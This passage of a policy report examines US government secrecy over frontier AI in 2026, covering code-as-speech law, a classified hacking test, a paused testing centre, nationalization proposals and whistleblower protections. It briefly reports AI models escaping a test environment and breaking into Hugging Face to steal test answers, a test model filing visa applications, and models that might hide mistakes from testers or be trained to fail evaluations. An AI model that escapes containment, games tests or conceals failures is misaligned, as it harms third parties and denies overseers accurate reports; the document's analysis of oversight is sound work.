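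That protection is strongest for outsiders. A university researcher or a newspaper could resist an order not to publish, but might still be prosecuted afterwards if Congress had made publication a crime. An employee who had accepted a clearance would be in a weaker position, as the former CIA analyst Frank Snepp found.

#### Bernstein and the status of code

The closest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The government treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules and told him he needed a licence. He argued that this prevented him from teaching his own work or discussing it at conferences. A district court ruled for him in 1996, treating source code, the form of a program that people write and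 read, as speech. A three-judge appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999 by two votes to one. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules first and the rehearing never took place.

The case therefore left no binding rule. It is persuasive support for a researcher's right to publish readable code as part of a scientific argument, but it did not settle whether the same right covers a company's commercial software or code that only a machine can use.

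Mark and Scher think weights would get less protection than papers or training code. Engineers read, criticize and teach algorithms, but nobody debates a model's individual weights. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the appeals judges denied that form protection. The judges actually left the question open because the Snuffle case did not involve object code. The comparison is still reasonable. Other courts have often accepted that code can be speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. In 2008, for example, a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

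If courts follow this reasoning, the government could require a licence to release a model more easily than it could ban a paper about the model's dangers. Mark and Scher say a licensing scheme that affects speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. If a judge had decided that access to a model was a form of speech, Lutnick's letter would have had trouble meeting those conditions.

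### Which routes would block the most warning?

The routes differ most in whether they could stop someone from saying that a model is dangerous and explaining why. They appear here in order of how much warning they could block, from most to least, assuming the government used each as far as the law plausibly allows.

| Rank | Route | What it could block | What people could still say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
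| 1 | New statute | Evidence of danger from any laboratory, including universities | General concerns without the technical evidence; courts might protect more |
| 2 | Classified contracts | Anything cleared staff learn on the contract, including a model's failures | Findings from commercial models; uncleared colleagues could speak freely |
| 3 | Voluntary agreements | Whatever the company has promised to withhold, which the public may not know | Reporters could publish; staff would risk their jobs and money |
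| 4 | Restricted Data | Nearly all detail on one subject, nuclear weapons | Whether tests took place and whether the company followed the advice |
| 5 | Defense Production Act and procurement | Little directly; companies may avoid public criticism | Almost everything, if the company accepts the commercial risk |
| 6 | Export controls | Discoveries by people who lose access to the model | Almost everything already known about the risks |
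| 7 | Patent secrecy orders | Technical details of one invention | That a model is dangerous, without explaining the invention |

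## How much US oversight of frontier AI is already secret?

So far, the US government has applied secrecy more to its own oversight of frontier AI than to the companies' research. Since June 2026, it has set out to measure models' hacking ability with a classified test and has refused to publish the rules it wrote for reviewing models. It has also withheld its results on individual American models. People who find a danger in a commercial model can still describe it, and the risk to their jobs is the same as before. But outsiders have lost most of their ability to check whether officials are reviewing the models well.

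### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to set up a review system within 60 days.

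The agencies had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and White House officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners. Officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before the signing, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). An early draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day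 government access to frontier models*.

The order attaches nondisclosure requirements to this early access. They protect the companies' trade secrets, but they could also stop an official who noticed a danger from telling anyone outside the review.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite the order as authority for a licence. Under another, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Officials still keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

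The NSA probably has the most influence of the three agencies. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The NSA has the technical skill for the job, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may have its own reasons to keep a model's capabilities secret.

### The testing centre stops publishing

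The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already been testing companies' AI models for their ability to hack and to help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to CyberScoop. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The order did not mention CAISI, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions from Axios about the omission.

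On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

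CAISI was also losing its leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as its head in April before the administration removed him. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

### Has publication resumed?

CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. By early December, NIST had also published an assessment of GLM-5.3, advice on preparing for incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It had published nothing since June that was mainly about an American model.

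The July assessments do include some information about American models. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released five months earlier. For the newest models, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives group averages in its text:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable models in the comparison, on average |
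| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Readers can therefore learn that the best American models come close to completing a simulated break-in, but cannot tell from the averages which model is the most dangerous.

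It is hard to say how much of this gap the June instruction caused. In 2024, under an earlier name, the centre published a pre-release test of an American model, done jointly with the British institute. But in the year before the halt, its published evaluations were already mainly of Chinese models. The Journal's sources said the halt would last while agencies implemented the order, and the last required step was finished in August. Four months later, the centre has still not published results for individual American models, which suggests a settled policy.

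CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official mission still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*), but unclassified evaluations are not necessarily published. If the White House can direct the testers informally, it can discourage an awkward report without classifying it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission told researchers to keep some unclassified work away from the press.

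### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6, but gave it only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this limit and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

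These statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank argues that a voluntary request means little when the government has just forced another company's models offline. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, but one twelve-day delay does not prove that every release now needs approval. The public also learned of the request on the first day, because OpenAI chose to announce it.

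### Who tried to find out more?

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was one of two members of Congress who wrote to the administration about CAISI. In a letter released on 26 June, he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the order's security aims and the NSA's involvement, but argued that published tests also help private researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI resumed publishing on Chinese models three weeks later, though nothing shows that his letter was the reason.

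In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that its recent reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". Fear of hackers does not easily explain this omission, because a finding that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party positions would not help an attacker.

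The administration finished its review framework in early August and kept it private. It said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon produced 132 pages, but the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance blacked out. The pages still showed that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, said that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

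Later in September the two sides reached an agreement in the case. Around the end of October, Cairncross's office wrote to the group and declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross was also one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing. The group at least knew what to ask for, because the executive order had announced a framework.

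### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump announced a task force to deal with AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

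Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the accord. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of the models.

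On 3 December the companies and the force agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | A staff team that watches for safety problems in its models |
| End of December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
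| End of December 2026 | A public schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic in-house rules that those controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by a board committee of independent members |

The accord adds people who might notice a danger, since external auditors would have access that reporters lack. But its promises are not legally binding, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies and the government also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

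### Who would read the incident reports?

The force also plans a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the force's vice-chairs, is building it. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

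This could become a valuable early-warning channel. The official who receives a report may be able to act on it immediately, and can compare reports from companies that would not share them with each other. A company may also admit more in private than it would in public.

The drawback is that the warning may stop there. NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between reporting an incident, which means formally notifying a government body, and sharing information, which also reaches other developers, researchers and civil society. Michael's system, as announced, is for reporting incidents.

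Suppose a company finds that a common training method makes its model hide mistakes from testers. If it tells only the government, other companies may keep using the method, and hospitals may keep relying on models trained that way. Officials could pass the warning on, but they would have to decide who needs it. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission sent fallout forecasts to film manufacturers but not to dairy farmers. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to check ordinary software flaws and distribute fixes, but a model's bad behaviour may have no quick fix.

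Having an intelligence chief in charge makes wide sharing less likely, because his agencies classify by habit. Under the ordinary rules, a company's own account of an incident should not become classified just because it sends officials a copy, so the company could still publish it. The government's analysis of that account could be classified. Companies have been disclosing such incidents. A CBS News video from around September covered an AI hacking incident that Anthropic had revealed, the fourth of its kind. It is impossible to know before the system exists whether companies will keep doing so once they have a private channel and officials who might prefer them to use it.

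### What is still public

| Information | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The executive order | Published |
| The test for covered frontier models and its threshold | Classified |
| The review framework | Withheld from the public; discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| US government results on the newest American models | Group averages only |
| US government assessments of Chinese models | Published again since July |
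| Companies' reports to the Super Intelligence Force | Reporting system still planned |
| Companies' own safety tests | Published in system cards, with the company choosing the contents |
| Tests by outside groups and the British government | Often published |

System cards are company documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They can be long and frank, but the company decides what to include. Independent research groups provide a partial check, and Budd's letter notes that leading companies regularly work with these groups.

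Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes hacking tests of AI models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In a public joint assessment, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They also cautioned that real networks differ from the simulated one, which had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers.

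This is close to what the classified American test is meant to measure. The two institutes published the outcomes and the conditions without giving readers a method of attack, so a test's results can be published while its details stay secret. But Americans can get results on American models from Britain only if the British government chooses to publish them and, for models whose weights are private, only if the companies give that government access.

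### Is there anything to hide?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. The questions and detailed answers might also show hackers which methods work. The reported fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons justifies protecting this material, just as it would be unwise to publish a model's correct answers about warhead design.

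Semafor also defended the secrecy, arguing that there "isn't a ball to hide yet" because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and most knowledge of AI safety is in private companies. It saw the framework's real use as giving the government early knowledge of what is coming. That could help with cyber attack and defence, which any government would keep private. Semafor conceded that the public would not accept secret tests for medicines or cars, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

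If the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm. Readers would also learn that the review is mainly a preview for officials and not a safety check, which matters to anyone who might be reassured by a government "green light". The argument for secrecy is stronger for the intelligence gained from a model than for the rules of the review.

Critics worry most about the rules. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, or delay one company's model to help a competitor. It presents these abuses as hypothetical and accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute has also warned that officials could use the choice of partners as a weapon. Nobody has shown that either abuse has happened. But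 to detect one, outsiders would need to know the criteria and who met them, and disclosing that information wouldn't reveal how to hack a network.

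## Would nationalizing frontier AI cut off the press and whistleblowers?

Nationalization means that the state owns or directly commands frontier AI development. This would not automatically make the work secret, but it would let the government classify it, which the government cannot do with most AI research today because that research does not belong to it. That is the main legal obstacle to secrecy. How much warning the public lost would depend on the kind of project, and proposals differ widely.

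### What the proposals say about secrecy

The best-known forecast is *The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The companies might "voluntarily" merge and work as contractors, as Boeing does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face strict vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He relied on Congress, the courts and the military chain of command to prevent abuses.

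The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches people at every mental task. It proposed long-term contracts for AI companies but did not say how secret the work should be.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists about how such a project might work. The report, parts of which are blacked out, concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It left open whether the government should own the laboratories or hire them. It called for strict security, but also for controls modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked.

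Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether to centralize AI development but asked how to make a centralized project less dangerous. She recommended protected ways for technical staff to object and stronger whistleblower laws. Her reporting channels would help warnings reach the project's leaders, its auditors and the president, but they are not designed to reach the public.

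Two proposals from 2026 start from distrust of the AI companies. In one, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They imagine national laboratories that answer to Congress and build open, transparent models, with computing run like a public utility.

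In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) proposes seizing frontier AI companies without paying for them. He complains that most people "have no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell whether the companies are building something deadly or committing fraud. He would use the Defense Production Act, which would put the president in command. The executive branch also decides what to classify, so a seizure meant to let the public see into the labs could leave it seeing even less.

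### Two kinds of national laboratory

National laboratories differ widely in how secret their work is. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, and also Fermilab, near Chicago, which publishes its work on particle physics.

An AI laboratory run like Fermilab could give the public more warning than a private company does now. Reporters could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private companies. Most civil servants may warn anyone, including a reporter, about a substantial and specific danger if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. But contractors run most national laboratories, and contractor employees have narrower protection.

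It would be hard to keep such a laboratory open. A model that can write software can often break into it, and since June 2026 officials have treated their tests of models' hacking ability as classified. The ban on classifying basic research would give little protection, because it does not cover work clearly related to national security. Schneier and Sanders would therefore need Congress to require openness in the law that creates the laboratory. Otherwise a later administration could classify much of the laboratory's work without changing the laboratory's name or owner.

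### Seven channels compared

The table compares an ordinary private company, a private company where some staff have clearances, and a classified state project.

| Channel | Private laboratory | Private laboratory with cleared staff | Classified state project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee speech | Limited by contracts and fear of dismissal | Same for commercial work; cleared staff may seek review first | Opinions, often after review; little evidence |
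| Resignation in protest | Can give reasons, short of trade secrets | Can give reasons that don't draw on classified work | Can say they are alarmed, but often not why |
| Reporters' sources | Risk their jobs and a lawsuit | Risk prison if the information is classified | Risk prison for almost anything useful |
| Outside testing | Anyone can test released models | Same, except for government versions | Only testers the government admits |
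| Rivals' disclosures | Competitors examine each other's products | Mostly the same | Few, if the companies have merged |
| Courts | A lawsuit can force out documents | The government can withhold some evidence | The government can withhold most evidence |
| Legislators | Any member can question any employee | Same for commercial work | Mainly a few committees, but Congress controls the budget |

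On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

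Readers could not check most of what Coxon said, and sceptics often dismiss such warnings as advertising. He was harder to dismiss because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. On a classified project, he could probably still have resigned and said he was frightened, but colleagues who wanted to back him up might first have had to submit their replies for prepublication review.

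Employees can also object to what their own company is about to do. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. If those negotiations had been classified, the employees might not have known to object.

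Sometimes the victim of an AI system discovers the danger before the developer does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so even under private ownership, outside testers could not have examined it beforehand.

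A state project might prevent such an escape by keeping its computers physically disconnected from the internet, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. But if a model escaped anyway and attacked someone, the victim might learn only that an attack had happened, because officials could classify its source.

### Who could have signed the July letter?

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A copy of that day's list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including Coxon. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere.

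The letter is a weak test of dissent because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. The letter is more useful as a test of what insiders can tell the public about their work, because 70 of them added comments.

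Suppose the same people had held clearances and worked on a classified project.

- Most US citizens could probably have signed the statement itself, since it gives an opinion on policy and reveals no technical facts. But it appeared days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and a slow review would have cost it that timing.
- Comments expressing general worry would probably have survived too. One Anthropic employee wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives.
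- The most informative comments would have been in trouble. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had "significantly increased our rate of progress". A foreign intelligence service would want to know exactly that.
- Reviewers might have removed job titles, because a list of who trains the models and who secures them would help foreign recruiters. Readers use those titles to judge whether a signatory knows anything.
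- Many foreign nationals would not have been on the project, since clearances normally go only to citizens. They could still have signed, but without inside knowledge. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of researchers at the American laboratories.
- Anonymous signatories would have taken a much bigger risk. If the project's staff list were secret, proving to the organizers that they worked there could itself have been a disclosure.

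So a classified version of the letter might have kept most of its American names but lost most of its evidence. Even that may be optimistic, because Szilard's 1945 petition was also an opinion about policy, and the Army classified it after the bomb had become public.

### Would whistleblower laws survive classification?

Two measures deal specifically with AI whistleblowers. California's governor signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in September 2025. Senators from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but it was still in committee a year later, according to BillTrack50.

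| Question | SB 53 | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| How serious must it be? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security |
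| Who can receive the report? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a manager or colleague able to act |
| Does it protect talking to reporters? | No | No |
| What about secret government work? | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Does not mention classified information; protects only "lawful" acts |

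Both measures would help at a private company. SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making these reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. A risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The danger must also come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, so a human-directed cyberattack would not qualify, however large. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, have no protection. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, although the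 employee can also sue.

A classified state project would largely fall outside California's SB 53. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If federal officials lawfully accepted a one-in-ten chance of disaster, an employee who reported it would not be reporting a catastrophic risk under the law. It's less clear whether a contractor's work for the government counts as federal activity. California's attorney general would also normally have no right to see the evidence, and federal law would override any state law that tried to grant one. SB 53 lets even private developers black out parts of their published safety documents to protect national security.

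The federal bill is stronger on paper. It would protect employees who report that a company failed to respond properly to a danger that AI "may pose", so they would not have to show that anyone had broken a law. It would also protect reports of weak security that might let someone steal a model. An employee punished for reporting could get the job back with double back pay, and could go to a jury if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide the complaint.

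But the bill protects only "lawful" acts, which would greatly weaken it on a classified project. Giving secret evidence to a regulator who lacks clearance is unlawful, so the bill would not protect it. A court could order an employer to take someone back, but probably could not restore the clearance the job required. The bill also defines an employer as someone engaged in commerce, which would probably not include a federal agency running its own laboratory.

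An existing law protects many government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the harms are and when they might come. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The existing law also excludes contractors' reports about intelligence agencies' activities, so it would offer little protection if the NSA ran the project.

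### Are the companies any better?

Defenders of a state project can reply that the companies already silence their staff, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying "to crack down on" staff they suspected of talking to the government. If neither the public nor the government knows what is happening inside a company, classifying its work would conceal less.

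That is a fair description of parts of the industry, but contracts are a weaker form of secrecy than classification. A legislature can void them, as California did for some warnings, and publicity made OpenAI drop its terms. An employee who faces prison for disclosing classified information has much less reason to expect that publicity will help.

Supporters also point out that the state answers to inspectors general, Congress and voters, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Aschenbrenner argues that these institutions have restrained the government's use of nuclear weapons for decades, whereas special arrangements for governing AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". Congress would also control a nationalized project's funding, which would give it more leverage than it has over a company financed by investors.

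This argument is persuasive for an open laboratory. But under classification, overseers depend on the project for information, and voters cannot punish officials for decisions they haven't heard about. Cleared congressional committees knew about the NSA's telephone records programme for years and let it continue. Inspectors general cannot order a project to stop, and recent dismissals have made their jobs less secure.

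The best argument for a state project is that it could make warnings easier to act on. Coxon reached 100 million people, but competing companies still had strong reasons to keep going. A Google engineer who signed the July letter wrote that competition seemed to push laboratories "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". A single national project could stop a training run without losing customers to an American competitor. Officials would still fear China, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this fear could lead them to accept more risk. A secret project might therefore respond better to warnings its leaders believed, but give outsiders less chance to object when those leaders dismissed one.

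### Could better security justify the silence?

Theft is a serious danger because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Harris and Harris report insiders' claims that foreign governments were regularly stealing weights. They also say executives at some laboratories shut down researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything.

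The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard weights and training methods, and perhaps to bring in government help. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a model deceived its testers, because disclosing that usually doesn't give a thief a model to run. Some cases are harder, because a detailed account of a failure can show an attacker how to reproduce it.

The security problem became public because insiders talked. Harris and Harris's earlier investigation included whistleblowers who thought poor security was endangering the country. Aschenbrenner had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. On a classified project, a similar memo would almost certainly be classified because it would describe a weakness in a secret facility.

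A large number of insiders would not guarantee a leak. A project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would need huge data centres and trillions of dollars, so outsiders would at least know it existed, but he expects the core team to number only a few hundred. With 300 insiders, Grimes's leak model gives a 0.4 to 19 percent chance of exposure within three years. Those rates are shaky, but they do not support relying on a leak. Wartime compartmentalization also kept hundreds of thousands of people from understanding what they were helping to build.

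### Control in pieces

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes state control of AI for broader reasons. He argues that a government able to control advanced computing would need intrusive surveillance powers, would hold back useful inventions, and would become dangerous because of its accumulated power. He prefers many developers working under existing law and professional standards. His argument also applies to early warning, since a danger that one company ignores may worry someone at another. It is weakened, however, by the fact that many of the July signatories blamed competition for pushing companies to go too fast.

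The US government may never formally nationalize frontier AI. Most technologies with military uses, including electricity and computing, stayed largely private, and a government can often protect its advantage by controlling only the last steps of production. Without a formal takeover, Washington would take control piecemeal through contracts, export orders and secret reviews, all of which it has used with AI companies since 2025.

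Under piecemeal control, most employees would not need security clearances, so it would probably block fewer warnings than a single classified project. But Congress would have no founding law to which it could add whistleblower protections, and employees might struggle to tell which facts had become secret. The first people to need clearances would probably be those who test models for hacking ability and knowledge of weapons, who are also the most likely to notice a serious danger first.

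## How can a secret programme let warnings out?

In the United States, the nuclear weapons programme comes closest to a working model of a secret programme that lets warnings out. Inspectors with security clearances have worked inside its plants since 1989 for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that advises the president and the Energy Secretary. The public can read many of their findings.

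### Inspectors at the weapons plants

Until 1988 the Energy Department both ran the weapons plants and judged whether they were safe. In the mid-1980s residents near a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, learned that it had contaminated wells. Documents released in 1986 showed what Hanford had put into the air, and two months after their release a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

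According to its website, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is meant to have five members, all civilian experts in nuclear safety, with at most three from one party. Its staff can enter the plants it oversees and read classified files. Resident inspectors at the main sites write short unclassified reports, which the board posts online.

The board can demand documents and summon witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its main power is to issue a formal recommendation. The Energy Secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it, and the public can read both the recommendation and the answer. A secretary who rejects a recommendation has to give reasons and tell Congress.

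In October 2009 the board used this power in a recommendation about the plutonium building at Los Alamos. The laboratory's own analysis showed that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose someone at the site boundary to more than a hundred times the dose in the department's guideline, even allowing for the safety systems. The board published this finding, and townspeople could follow the argument without learning anything about weapon design. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed combustible material and began strengthening the building.

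The arrangement depends on the board's access, which the department tried to narrow in 2018 with an order limiting what its staff could share. Congress responded with a law, passed in December 2019, that guaranteed the board "prompt and unfettered access". The same law stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, which made it easier for the board to run out of members.

By August 2025 the safety board had only two members, one short of a quorum, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless new members arrived. Exchange Monitor reported that Summers had delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy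 Department. Safety reviews were continuing, including one of the Los Alamos plutonium building, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The inspectors could therefore still describe a danger, but without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue the formal recommendations that the energy secretary must answer.

### Other overseers

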